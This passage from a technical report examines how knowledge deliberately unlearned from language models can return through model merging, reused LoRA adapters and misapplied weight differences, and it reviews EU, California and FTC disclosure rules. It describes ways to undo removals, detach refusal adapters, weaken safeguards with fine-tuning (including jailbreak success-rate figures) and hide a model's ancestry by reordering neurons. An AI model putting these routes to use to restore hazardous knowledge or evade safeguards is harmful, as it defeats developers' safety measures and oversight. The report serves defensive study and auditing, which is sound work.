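Zhang and colleagues propose choosing the share that gives the highest accuracy on a small calibration set, possibly of images the model should still recognise. But among the merged models in the table, both kinds of retained accuracy are highest at a share of 90 per cent, which restores the aeroplanes almost completely. The paper's main result matches a share of 65 per cent. A developer who tunes a merge only on the abilities worth keeping may well choose a share that reverses the removal.

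A simple model explains why the knowledge came back so suddenly. CLIP labels a picture an aeroplane if "aeroplane" scores higher than every other label. Suppose that, for one picture, the right label leads by 2 points in the original and trails by 6 in the unlearned model. If the gap changes in proportion to the weights, which is roughly true for small changes, the merged model gets the picture right once

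λ > 6 / (6 + 2) = 75 per cent

If the right label trailed by only half a point in the unlearned model, a 20 per cent share of the earlier weights would be enough to restore it. A removal that only just hides an answer is therefore much easier to reverse than one that pushes the answer's score far below the others.

This suggests the CLIP figures may understate the risk in the running example. The CLIP unlearning was so severe that even with 10 per cent of the original mixed in, the model got only 1 per cent of ImageNet right. The developer's cleaned model has kept its general abilities, so the removal probably changed it less, and a smaller share of θ_old might reverse the removal. The CLIP removal was also narrow. The merged model from the main experiment still recognised 45.7 per cent of ImageNet's aeroplanes, compared with 51.9 per cent for the original.

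A merge can also weaken a removal without changing any answers. In the example with the 6-point gap, an equal merge still gives the wrong label, but the gap shrinks to 2 points. The merged model would do no better on a question-and-answer test than the model did before the merge, but it might regain the knowledge sooner in a relearning test.

### Recovering abilities lost by accident

Developers sometimes mix in older weights to recover abilities a model lost in later training. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, cite a 2024 study in which Lin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models forget some of what they knew, and that averaging weights reduced this forgetting. A study by He and colleagues found that tuning the merging coefficient and discarding small changes, as TIES does,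 help a merged model keep its base model's knowledge.

Harmon and colleagues got less encouraging results. They merged three models of about seven billion parameters, two trained for reasoning and one for programming, each with the checkpoint it had started from. Even a small share of the earlier weights reduced the performance of the programming model and one of the reasoning models. The other reasoning model improved slightly overall but got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly before the merge.

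The paper suggests two possible reasons. Its experiments merged only two checkpoints at a time, whereas earlier studies often merged eight or more. Training may also have moved the weights further than is usual in work on merging. If distance was the reason, the result gives little reassurance about merging θ_old with θ_clean, which are probably much closer together than a base model and a fully trained reasoning model.

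These studies all concern accidental forgetting, whereas unlearning deliberately pushes a model away from particular knowledge. Merging might reverse unlearning less easily than accidental forgetting, because the model may rank the removed answers far below the alternatives, or more easily, because the edit may be small. We can't tell which from these studies.

A developer's ordinary tests may also encourage the wrong choice. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters built a model for legal and other professional work on top of Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, and assembled tests to check that it had kept the original model's knowledge. A deliberate removal looks like accidental forgetting on such tests. If the developer in the running example adjusted λ until the merged model matched θ_old on every subject, including biology, they would undo the removal.

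The method that Harmon and colleagues use to measure forgetting could help to detect this. They compare models question by question instead of by average score, because remembering one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. They also estimate how many answers would change by luck. On a test with k options per question, the share expected to change from wrong to right is

(1 − a_before)(1 − a_after) / (k − 1)

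where a_before and a_after are the two models' scores. If the cleaned model scores 25 per cent on a four-option test and the merged model scores 30 per cent, luck alone would turn 17.5 per cent of the questions from wrong to right. Only a surplus above that suggests returning knowledge. The formula assumes that the two models guess independently. Two closely related models probably make many of the same guesses, so the true figure for luck should be lower.

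### Merging that erases knowledge

Merging can also destroy knowledge, particularly if only one of the models has it. Hess and colleagues showed this with image classifiers. They trained one copy on pictures that sometimes had a small coloured patch in the corner, with a different colour for each class, and trained another copy with patches of grey noise instead. Each copy was right more than 98.5 per cent of the time when its kind of patch was present.

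As Hess and colleagues moved the weights from one copy towards the other, the ability to use either kind of patch faded quickly. The ability to recognise ordinary pictures, which both copies had, survived. Merging successive versions of one model preserved more than merging copies trained separately, and raised accuracy on ordinary pictures from 61.3 per cent before either task to 62.69 per cent. But knowledge found in only one version still faded quickly. Hess and colleagues say this agrees with earlier experiments on language models by Zaman and colleagues.

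After a removal, only θ_old has the knowledge of pathogens, so an equal merge might weaken that knowledge as it weakened the use of the patches. The CLIP result at 50 per cent fits this. But the comparison is limited because a coloured patch is an isolated clue, while knowledge of pathogens overlaps with general biology, which both models have. The developer may also merge several uncleaned models with one cleaned model, so that most of the merged models have the dangerous knowledge.

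Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used merging as part of an unlearning method. Their entry came second among 26 teams in a contest to make a language model forget selected documents and invented biographies. They trained two unlearned versions of the model with different settings, one of which forgot too much and the other too little. They then merged the two versions' adapters with TIES.

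One test checked whether an attacker could tell from the model's predictions which texts had been in its training data. A score of 0.5 means the attacker can only guess. The two versions scored 0.022 and 0.818 before merging, and the merged model scored 0.501. The merged model's overall score, which also covers forgetting and general knowledge, was 0.806, compared with 0.481 and 0.504 for the two versions. Plain linear merging of the same two versions gave an overall score of 0.244, worse than either version alone. A merged model's behaviour can therefore fall outside the range of the models it was made from.

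The balance did not hold on the organisers' unreleased data, where the merged model scored 0.048 out of 1 on the attacker test. The merged model also tended to write strings of repeated digits, and it scored 0.35 on 50 common-knowledge questions, compared with 0.88 for the original model, so some of the apparent forgetting was damage to the model. Both versions had already gone through unlearning before they were merged, so the experiment offers some support for merging cleaned models with each other, but none for merging a cleaned model with an uncleaned one.

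Old checkpoints can even help with removal. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Model State Arithmetic for Machine Unlearning*, start from a checkpoint θ_0 saved before the model had seen the unwanted data. They fine-tune it on that data to get θ_1, and subtract the resulting change from the finished model θ_D:

θ_unlearned = θ_D − α(θ_1 − θ_0)

Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. After unlearning two of the authors, their best version failed to give the true answer to 78 per cent of the questions about them, compared with 15 per cent before unlearning and 93 per cent for a model that had never trained on those authors. RMU reached 70 per cent. There are 20 questions per author, so the lead over RMU is only three questions out of 40. They also report that a checkpoint can still be useful when a trillion tokens of training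 separate it from the unwanted data, although closer checkpoints work better.

An old checkpoint therefore brings removed knowledge into a merge only if it was saved after the model learned that knowledge. Merging θ_clean with a checkpoint from before the model learned about pathogens would dilute the removal but would not add knowledge of pathogens. In practice, such a checkpoint may not exist, because a model trained on a broad sample of the internet probably picks up some virology throughout its training. Sets of invented authors are different because researchers add them at the end.

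A merge is most likely to restore removed knowledge when most of the combined weight comes from models that still have it and the removal barely hid it. If all the models went through the same removal, the knowledge should stay hidden, except for any of it they learned again later. An equal merge of θ_old and θ_clean lies between these cases. Judging by the evidence from image models, it would restore few complete answers but could leave the knowledge easier to relearn.

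### Merging with other people's models

The uncleaned weights may come from outside the company. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who builds on an open-weight model cannot control what data it was trained on. Other people can build on the same model, and someone who publishes a version specialised in French or mathematics has no particular reason to remove its knowledge of pathogens first.

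Suppose θ_old itself came from a public model θ_base through further training d, so that θ_old = θ_base + d. Someone else has trained the same public model in French, which gives θ_base + f. An equal merge of the French model with θ_clean is

½(θ_base + d + δ) + ½(θ_base + f) = θ_base + ½(d + δ + f)

The merge undoes half of the removal, even though the French model's makers never had access to θ_old. The merged model could also gain hazardous knowledge that θ_old never had, if the makers had trained the French model on such material.

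A good safety score for the outside model doesn't rule this out. Most safety tests in *MergeBench* measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. A model can refuse consistently and still have the knowledge, so a merge could raise the refusal rate while weakening the removal. The developer has to test the merged model for the removed knowledge.

### What trace a merge leaves

Merging leaves less evidence than distillation or training on generated data, because it doesn't require a dataset or a training run. The clearest trace is the command or configuration file that lists the models and their shares. Even that can be incomplete, since a file name such as "maths-final" doesn't show whether the maths model started from θ_old or θ_clean.

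If the list is missing, a developer who still has θ_old and θ_clean can estimate from the weights how much of the removal survives:

s = (θ_merged − θ_old) · δ / ‖δ‖²

This value is 1 for θ_clean and 0 for θ_old. For the equal merge in the running example, it is 0.5 if the mathematics training changed the weights in directions unrelated to δ. Because it is an average over all the weights, a value of 0.5 after a TIES merge could mean that half of the changes survived in full and the other half disappeared. Later training may also have moved the weights along δ for other reasons.

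An outsider would have to infer the model's ancestry by comparing its weights with those of published models. Very similar weights are good evidence that two models share a starting point, since models trained from different random weights would not normally match number by number. Someone could hide the match by reordering the neurons, which moves the weights without changing the model's answers. Alignment methods like Crisostomi's may be able to undo the reordering.

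Such a comparison is much less useful for telling θ_old from θ_clean. If the removal changed the weights by 0.1 per cent of their overall length, the cosine similarity between the two models, which is 1 for weights pointing in exactly the same direction, would be at least 0.9999995. A merged model that matches one would match the other almost equally well.

Even if θ_old is public, an outsider who subtracts it from the merged model gets only the sum of all the later changes. Without θ_clean or δ, the outsider can't tell from that sum whether the merged model keeps half of a large removal or all of a small one.

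## Reusing adapters and saved weight differences

The last step in the running example attaches an adapter to the cleaned model to make the model write reports in a customer's fixed format. A colleague trained this adapter on θ_old. The adapter doesn't dilute the removal as merging does, because it adds to the cleaned weights instead of replacing some of them with older ones. The removed knowledge can still return if the adapter contains it, or if the removal only suppressed it and the adapter makes it accessible again. Other problems arise when the removal is itself an adapter, or when a developer reuses the difference between the wrong pair of models.

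### What an adapter adds

Most adapters for language models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*, give the standard formula for one weight matrix:

W = W_0 + (α/r)BA

W_0 is the original matrix, which training leaves unchanged. B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank. Their product has the same shape as W_0, but storing B and A separately takes far fewer numbers. α sets the strength of the update. B starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until training changes B.

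A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters, about 0.8 per cent of the matrix's 16.8 million. A rank-16 adapter for all the linear layers of a typical seven-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters.

A developer can keep the adapter as a separate file and attach it when needed, or fold it in by calculating W once and saving it in place of W_0. The outputs are the same apart from rounding, but a folded adapter needs no extra computation when the model runs.

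### When the removal is itself an adapter

Some unlearning methods leave the original weights unchanged and make the whole removal through an adapter. *BLADE* (2026) does this with ordinary LoRA matrices. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* instead inserts a square matrix U after the feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, where earlier research suggests that much factual knowledge is stored. U starts as the identity matrix, so at first it has no effect. For each forget example, the researchers find the shift in a layer's output that would make the model more confident in the original answer. They then choose U to push the output the opposite way, but only along directions that the retain text hardly uses.

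On Zephyr-7B, an open model, this lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.5 per cent to 37.0 per cent, or to 35.8 per cent with a low-rank version. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, from 60.8 per cent to 48.7 and 49.3 per cent respectively. Removing the adapter restores the original Zephyr and its biology score of 64.5 per cent.

*BLADE* presents this as an advantage, because a developer who can switch the adapter off can easily debug the model or reverse a mistake. But the removal then also depends on a setting in the serving program. Suppose the developer in the running example used an adapter for the removal, and the serving program allows only one adapter at a time. Attaching the customer's formatting adapter would detach the removal adapter, and the customer would receive reports from θ_old.

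Safeguards that make a model refuse requests can also be detachable. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a refusal adapter for Qwen2.5-7B that reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreak prompts from 40.05 to 7.80 per cent and lowered the model's MMLU score by about one point. They recommend such adapters as plug-and-play safety patches. Removing the adapter restores the original model, including its weakness to those prompts.

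*MLUBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, describes a system that applies an unlearning adapter only to prompts that seem to need it and sends all others to the original model. A hazardous question that the system fails to recognise would therefore reach a model that still has all its knowledge.

If a developer uses several unlearning adapters, omitting one may not fully restore the knowledge it was trained to remove. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) trains a separate adapter for each removal request and then merges them. When the researchers left out the adapter for one request, the merged model still showed some unlearning of that material, because the other adapters had also partly removed it. Omitting all the adapters would restore the original model.

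Folding the adapter in prevents these accidents, because there is no longer a separate part to leave out. *BID-LoRA* (2026) folds in three adapters after training, one each for forgetting, retaining and learning new material. Folding does not remove the knowledge any more thoroughly, though, since the model's outputs stay the same. Anyone who has both the folded model and the adapter file can recover W_0, apart from rounding errors, by subtracting (α/r)BA.

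Folding the adapter into the model's weights also exposes the removal to compression, which can round small edits away. If the adapter stays separate, the developer can round the original weights and keep the adapter at full precision.

### An old adapter on a cleaned model

Now suppose that the removal changed the weights themselves, as in the running example. If D is the part of δ that belongs to one matrix, attaching an adapter trained on θ_old gives

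W_clean + (α/r)BA = W_old + D + (α/r)BA

The weight change that removed the knowledge stays fully in place, so any knowledge that returns must come from the adapter's update, BA, or from BA's effect on what the removal left in the model.

If some of the reports used to train the adapter were about pathogens, the adapter may have stored part of their content. To set up an unlearning test, *MAAT* (2026) deliberately teaches a model a set of facts through a LoRA adapter and keeps the adapter separate from the base model.

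Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much information an adapter can store. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. The base model can't help predict random tokens, so if the trained model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the adapter must have stored the difference. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per adapter parameter, compared with 3.95 bits per parameter for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per adapter parameter.

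At 2 bits per parameter, the 40-million-parameter adapter described above could store 10 megabytes, enough for well over a million words of uncompressed text. A rank-1 adapter on the same model could store about 100,000 words. A laboratory protocol is far shorter than that, so an adapter's small file size is not evidence that it lacks the removed knowledge.

This is a rough estimate because Tan and colleagues did not test models as large as seven billion parameters. They also trained some adapters for 256,000 steps to fill them, and the totals were 14 to 34 per cent lower after only 16,000 steps. Capacity also depends on which layers the adapter modifies. On the smaller Qwen model, adapters on the feed-forward layers stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while adapters of similar size on the attention layers stored only 0.53. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also reports that total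 capacity grows with rank, but that low ranks can store more per parameter, whereas Tan and colleagues found the reverse. Even at 0.53 bits per parameter, an attention-only adapter on the larger model could store about a megabyte.

How much an adapter stores depends on how it was trained. Tan and colleagues hid secret numbers in the answers to some training examples. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the answers directly, stored 92 per cent of the information in two-digit secrets and 60 per cent in eight-digit ones. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, stored none, because it rewards only answers that the model writes itself, and the model rarely or never guessed the secrets. An adapter trained to imitate reports is therefore more likely to contain their details than one trained with rewards for correct formatting.

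What an adapter stores also depends on how well θ_old predicted the training data beforehand. Each training step is proportional to the gap between the target and the model's own probability, so the adapter would store little about facts that θ_old already predicted well and would mostly store details that were new to it. If the colleague had trained on the same reports after the removal, the adapter might have stored more of the removed knowledge, because θ_clean would have predicted it less well. This is an inference from the training rule, and it suggests that an adapter's training data matters at least as much as the date it was trained.

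An adapter trained only on sales reports would not store knowledge about pathogens, but it might still revive suppressed knowledge in the model. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA training recovered unlearned material faster than retraining all the weights, even when the unlearning had changed all of them. In *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025), LoRA adapters restored celebrities' faces that an image model had supposedly unlearned. But in both studies the researchers trained the adapters to recover the material, which pushes a model toward recovery much more strongly than training on sales reports would.

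No published study appears to have attached an adapter trained before a removal to the unlearned model and then tested for the removed knowledge. The usual control for a relearning test, a model retrained from new random weights, would not work here because an adapter trained on θ_old would not fit it. Researchers could instead train a second adapter on θ_clean with the same harmless reports. If θ_clean recovered more of the removed knowledge with the old adapter than with the new one, some of that recovery would come from θ_old.

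### What adapters do to refusals

There is more evidence on adapters that change whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) tested whether one safety adapter could serve several versions of a model. They weakened the safeguards of an instruction-tuned model, trained an adapter to restore them, and attached it to four other versions of the same model, each fine-tuned for a different task. Across five models, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer (the attack success rate) fell by an average of 11.48 percentage points.

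An adapter made on one version of a model can therefore work on closely related versions, so an adapter from θ_old could plausibly work on θ_clean. However, Wang and colleagues used a few examples to adjust the adapter's strength in each layer for each version, whereas the developer in the running example would attach the adapter unchanged.

Adapters can also weaken safeguards. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 examples, 1,000 of them unsafe. The attack success rate rose from 2.69 to 60.58 per cent. They included the unsafe examples because harmless training had weakened safeguards only inconsistently in their earlier trials. Wang and colleagues measured a smaller average rise of 7.70 points after fine-tuning on ordinary classification and reasoning tasks.

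In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters in professional fields such as medicine and law for seven models. The attack success rate was 69.8 per cent with domain data alone and 1.4 per cent when the training data also included safety examples. The base models had never learned to refuse, so the adapters did not remove any safeguards. But the comparison shows that an adapter's training data can determine whether the combined model refuses. People who download an adapter from a public collection usually cannot inspect that data.

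A small change may be enough to switch a model between refusing and answering, but it cannot supply the steps of a protocol the model no longer contains. The comparison with refusal is most useful for suppressed knowledge, because a model with suppressed knowledge, like one that refuses, still has the information. It does not suggest that a formatting adapter could restore facts that are no longer in the weights.

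### Adding a saved weight difference

A weight difference can change every weight in a model, and whether it undoes a removal depends on which two models the developer subtracted. In the running example, the mathematics model is θ_old + μ. Subtracting θ_old from it leaves μ, and adding that to the cleaned model gives

θ_clean + μ = θ_old + δ + μ

The result has both the full removal and the full mathematics training. But suppose a script always subtracts the current base model, which is now θ_clean. The saved difference is then

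(θ_old + μ) − θ_clean = μ − δ

and adding it to the cleaned model gives

θ_clean + (μ − δ) = θ_old + μ

The removal has gone. The table follows one weight that the removal lowered from 0.50 to 0.40 and the mathematics training raised by 0.03.

| Base model subtracted | Saved difference | Weight after adding it to θ_clean |
|---|---|---|
| θ_old | 0.53 − 0.50 = 0.03 | 0.43 |
| θ_clean | 0.53 − 0.40 = 0.13 | 0.53 |

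A developer might notice that the second result is the old mathematics model. The mistake is harder to notice if further training has since changed the cleaned model's weights by ν, because the result, θ_old + μ + ν, matches no existing model. Adding the difference at reduced strength λ undoes a fraction λ of the removal.

If the later model has the removal and the earlier one does not, the sign of ν reverses and the saved difference is δ + ν. Adding this difference to θ_clean, which already has the removal, applies the removal twice and might damage related abilities.

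The weight difference between two models that both predate the removal can still contain hazardous knowledge, even though it does not contain −δ. If the training that turned the earlier model into the later one included papers on pathogens, the difference may include what the model learned from them.

Transferring weight differences from one model version to another works well enough to tempt developers. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtracted the weights of base Llama 3.0 8B from those of its instruction-tuned version and added the difference to base Llama 3.1, with no further training. The table gives scores in per cent.

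| Test | Llama 3.1 base | With the difference from 3.0 | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |

The difference carried over the ability to follow instructions almost perfectly but did not improve general knowledge. In the other direction, adding the Llama 3.1 difference to the Llama 3.0 base model raised its MMLU score from 66.7 to 70.0 per cent. Llama 3.0's own instruction tuning had lowered the score to 64.9, so the gain probably comes from something specific to the later training. That could be knowledge or better reasoning, since MMLU tests both.

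A weight difference transfers well only between closely related models. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five checkpoints of OLMo 2 on mathematics and added the weight differences from some checkpoints to others. The final checkpoint scored 65.5 per cent on GSM8K without fine-tuning. Adding the difference from a slightly earlier checkpoint raised its score to 77.1 per cent, slightly higher than its own fine-tuning did. With the difference from the earliest checkpoint, it scored only 19.6 per cent. θ_old and θ_clean are probably close enough for transfer to work, so a developer who added μ − δ by mistake might see good mathematics scores and not notice the error.

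Researchers are also trying to make such reuse easier. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) presents a method for transferring fine-tuning to a new version of a model without retraining or extra data, and discusses how to handle versions with different numbers of layers. If such methods become common, developers will have more reason to keep old weight differences.

Adapters and weight differences are not always distinct, because a developer can compress a weight difference into an adapter by keeping only its strongest directions. If the removal was originally a rank-16 adapter, another rank-16 adapter can hold −δ exactly. A developer who creates an adapter this way but subtracts the wrong base model could therefore reverse the whole removal with a small file.

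### What trace adapters and weight differences leave

An adapter usually comes with a configuration file that gives its rank, its scaling factor, the layers it changes and the name of its base model. The name may not identify the exact version. If the developer replaced θ_old with θ_clean under the same name, the configuration file of an adapter trained on θ_old would appear to refer to θ_clean. The program that attaches the adapter would not report an error, because the matrices in both models have the same shapes. A cryptographic hash of the base weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, would distinguish the two models.

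Weight differences are easier to misidentify because a file of differences need not name either model. A developer who still has δ can test a saved difference τ by calculating

c = −(τ · δ) / ‖δ‖²

If the mathematics training is unrelated to the removal, c is 0 for μ and 1 for μ − δ. A value near 1 strongly suggests that adding the file would undo the removal, but a value near 0 is only limited reassurance, because the difference may contain hazardous knowledge learned in some other way. To repair adapters, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues use a more elaborate comparison, between an adapter and the weight change made by safety training. They shrink the parts of the adapter that don't align with that change, which reduced the attack success rate from 60.58 per cent to 1.73 per cent.

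Once a developer folds an adapter into a model's weights and deletes the adapter file, the model no longer has a separate component to inspect. Someone who has the weights from just before the folding can still subtract them from the new weights. If the difference in every changed matrix has rank 16, apart from rounding noise, that is good evidence of a rank-16 adapter, because full fine-tuning would almost never produce it. Further training of all the weights soon hides this pattern.

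If a separate adapter performs the removal, running the model without it leaves no trace in any weight file, because the base model and the adapter do not change. Only the serving program's configuration and logs can show which adapters were attached when the model answered a particular request.

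## What existing rules and documents already require developers to disclose

Companies usually don't publish the training commands, merge configurations and adapter files that would reveal distillation, merging or adapter reuse. Several laws now require developers to disclose part of how they built a model. Legislators wrote most of these laws with copyright, privacy and competition in mind, so they cover a model's training data in more detail than the other models used to build it.

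### The EU's technical documentation

The European Union's AI Act has had separate rules in force since 2 August 2025 for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Under Article 53(1)(a), as the law firm Taylor Wessing summarises it, the provider of such a model must write technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model. The provider must keep this up to date and give it to the authorities on request. The main authority is the European Commission's AI Office. Some open-source models are exempt.

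The European Commission (2025) also published a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign it can use its *Model Documentation Form* to meet the documentation duty. Five of the form's fields are relevant to how removed knowledge returns.

| Field | What the provider enters | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Model dependencies | Names of any general-purpose models "previously placed on the market" that the provider modified or fine-tuned | Authorities and companies that build on the model |
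| Data provenance | A tick if the provider created synthetic data that is not public | Authorities and companies that build on the model |
| How data was obtained and selected | Among other things, the "models and methods used to generate synthetic data" | Authorities |
| Design specifications of the training process | The main training stages and techniques, in about 400 words | Authorities |
| Model authenticity | Evidence of the model's identity, such as a secure hash | Authorities |

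Developers must give companies that build on the model the information meant for them without being asked, but authorities have to request theirs, state the purpose and keep the answers confidential.

In the running example, the developer would have to tell only the authorities that θ_old generated the questions and answers. A company that builds on the cleaned model would learn only that the developer had used some synthetic data. That company may later merge the model or attach an old adapter to it.

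Distillation is a training technique, so it belongs in the description of the training stages, but the provider does not have to name the teacher model there. The dependencies field probably covers a merge with someone else's public model, such as the French one in the earlier example. It does not cover the in-house mathematics model, which was never on the market. If θ_old had been on the market, the developer would already have listed it as the model they made θ_clean from, so the entry would look the same whether or not they later merged θ_old back in. The form has no field for reused adapters.

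### The EU's public summary of training data

Article 53(1)(d) also requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, and open-source models are not exempt. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the notice, enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

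The template's section on synthetic data covers training "directly on the outputs of another AI model, in particular through model distillation". A teacher's probabilities are outputs, so logit distillation should count, although the tick-box question refers only to "synthetic AI-generated data". On-policy distillation probably counts too, because the template gives AI feedback through reinforcement learning as an example. It is less clear whether a reference model in a KL penalty counts, since few developers would think of it as a source of data.

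The template requires the provider to name the teacher if it is on the market. For any other teacher, including the provider's own unreleased models, the template requires only "information about" the model. This information must include a general description of the model's training data only if the provider knows it and other people need it to exercise their rights, or if omitting it would let the provider evade the rest of the template. The developer in the running example could therefore write that an earlier in-house model generated some of the data, without mentioning that this model still had the removed knowledge.

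A provider does not have to report the use of AI models "to clean or enrich data" as synthetic data. The template's examples are depth maps and text descriptions of images. It is unclear whether enrichment includes paraphrasing, which passed on a teacher model's preference in Gisler and colleagues' experiment.

Providers report generated datasets published by third parties in a different section, on public datasets. There, they name only datasets that make up more than 3 per cent of the public training data of their type, and they need not identify the models that generated them. A developer could download a large published set of an uncleaned model's answers and comply fully by linking to it.

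Providers must also describe how they filtered illegal content out of their training data, but they don't have to mention filtering out legal content, such as virology papers. The Commission says it asks about distillation because the information may help companies understand how others have used their models. That purpose doesn't require the template to distinguish between versions of a teacher model from before and after knowledge was removed.

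If a provider trains its model on additional data after release and this would change the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Merging models and attaching an existing adapter use no additional training data in the ordinary sense, so probably neither would require an update. One summary may cover several versions of a model if its content would be the same for each, so θ_old and θ_clean could share one if the developer unlearned with text already in the training data.

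Outsiders who modify a released model must name the original model and summarise the data they used to modify it, but only if the change is large enough to make them providers themselves. The Commission's separate guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model. Merging itself takes almost no computation, so most people who publish merged models will have no duty to report anything unless the training of the other merged models counts towards the threshold.

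For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries of training content in January 2026, before enforcement began. They found four from smaller providers but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also found a Microsoft document that resembled the template but did not claim to follow it.

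Each of the five documents was scored against up to 242 criteria. For transparency about synthetic data, three scored 100 per cent and Microsoft's scored 8.89 per cent. The summary for Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B scored 60 per cent because it lacked the field for models on the market that were used to generate synthetic data, and gave that information in the next field instead.

SmolLM3-3B was also a modified version of an earlier model, but its summary gave no details about that model. Blankvoort and colleagues did not deduct points for this, because they were unsure what the law requires when the earlier model has no summary of its own. Many models on sale today derive from models that predate August 2025, so this gap could affect many of them until the 2027 deadline.

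### California's transparency laws

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers to publish documentation on their websites about their training data. Since 1 January 2026, it has applied to generative AI that the public in California can use, including systems released as far back as 2022.

Developers must state whether they used "synthetic data generation", but they don't have to name the model that generated the data or explain why they used it. The definition is also narrow, covering only the use of seed data to create artificial data with "some of the statistical characteristics of the seed data". This fits a hospital generating realistic patient records better than it fits θ_old answering a list of questions, and it fits a teacher's probabilities even less well.

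The law is more useful than the EU template in two respects. Developers must state whether they cleaned or processed their datasets and why, which should cover filters that remove pathogen research as well as those that remove illegal content. They must also give the dates when they first used the datasets, which could help readers work out whether a dataset entered training before or after a removal.

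The law requires new documentation before each "substantial modification", meaning any update that "materially changes" how the system functions or performs. A merge or a new adapter could easily qualify. But since the documentation describes datasets, the developer could update it without mentioning the merge. At most, they would have to add the data used to train the mathematics model, because they arguably used that data to develop the merged model too.

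California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. This total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Developers must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model of this size, giving details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The Act doesn't require developers to name the teacher models, merged models or adapters used to make a model.

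SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could matter to a developer who keeps citing the removal of pathogen knowledge in a risk summary after a merge has undone it. The prohibition would give the developer a legal reason to track later steps such as merging, even though the law does not require publishing them.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes ordered companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the first such order came in 2019 and required the deletion of algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part, from" data that Cambridge Analytica had taken from Facebook users. These orders are relevant because the FTC had to decide how far responsibility for the data extends to models made from other models. However, they do not apply to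 lawfully obtained research on pathogens.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and developed face recognition. In a 2021 case, the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

Under this wording, the company would have to delete any model it had used the photos to develop, even if it had since removed all knowledge of them from the model through unlearning.

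A merged descendant would probably fall under the order as well. Its weights are averaged partly from weights the company trained on users' photos, so the company developed it "in part" using those photos. The order sets no minimum share, so mixing in more of another model would not exempt it.

It is less clear whether the order covers a distilled student. If the student learned from the teacher's responses to users' photos, the company used those photos directly and the order applies. If it learned only from responses to public photos, the answer depends on whether using a teacher developed with users' photos counts as using those photos to develop the student.

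The main argument for the broader reading is the order's purpose. Under the narrower reading, a company could keep most of what it had gained from the photos by doing one more training run. The main argument against the broader reading is the order's wording. It defines face embeddings, the numerical descriptions that these systems make of a face, as data "derived in whole or in part from" an image, but uses the phrase "developed … using" for models. The company's lawyers could argue that the FTC deliberately chose a narrower term for models. The argument from purpose seems stronger, but no court appears to have decided the point. An adapter trained on top of one of the deleted models would raise the same question.

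The FTC used broader wording in a later case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in its shops. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) covers photos and videos of customers and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". A teacher's answers are data derived in part from the photos it was trained on, and a student is derived from those answers. This wording therefore applies much more easily to a distilled student.

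Rite Aid also had to identify every third party, other than government bodies, that had received the photos or anything derived from them, instruct each one to delete the material, and demand written confirmation. To do this, a company needs a record of which models were derived from which, although the order does not explicitly require one.

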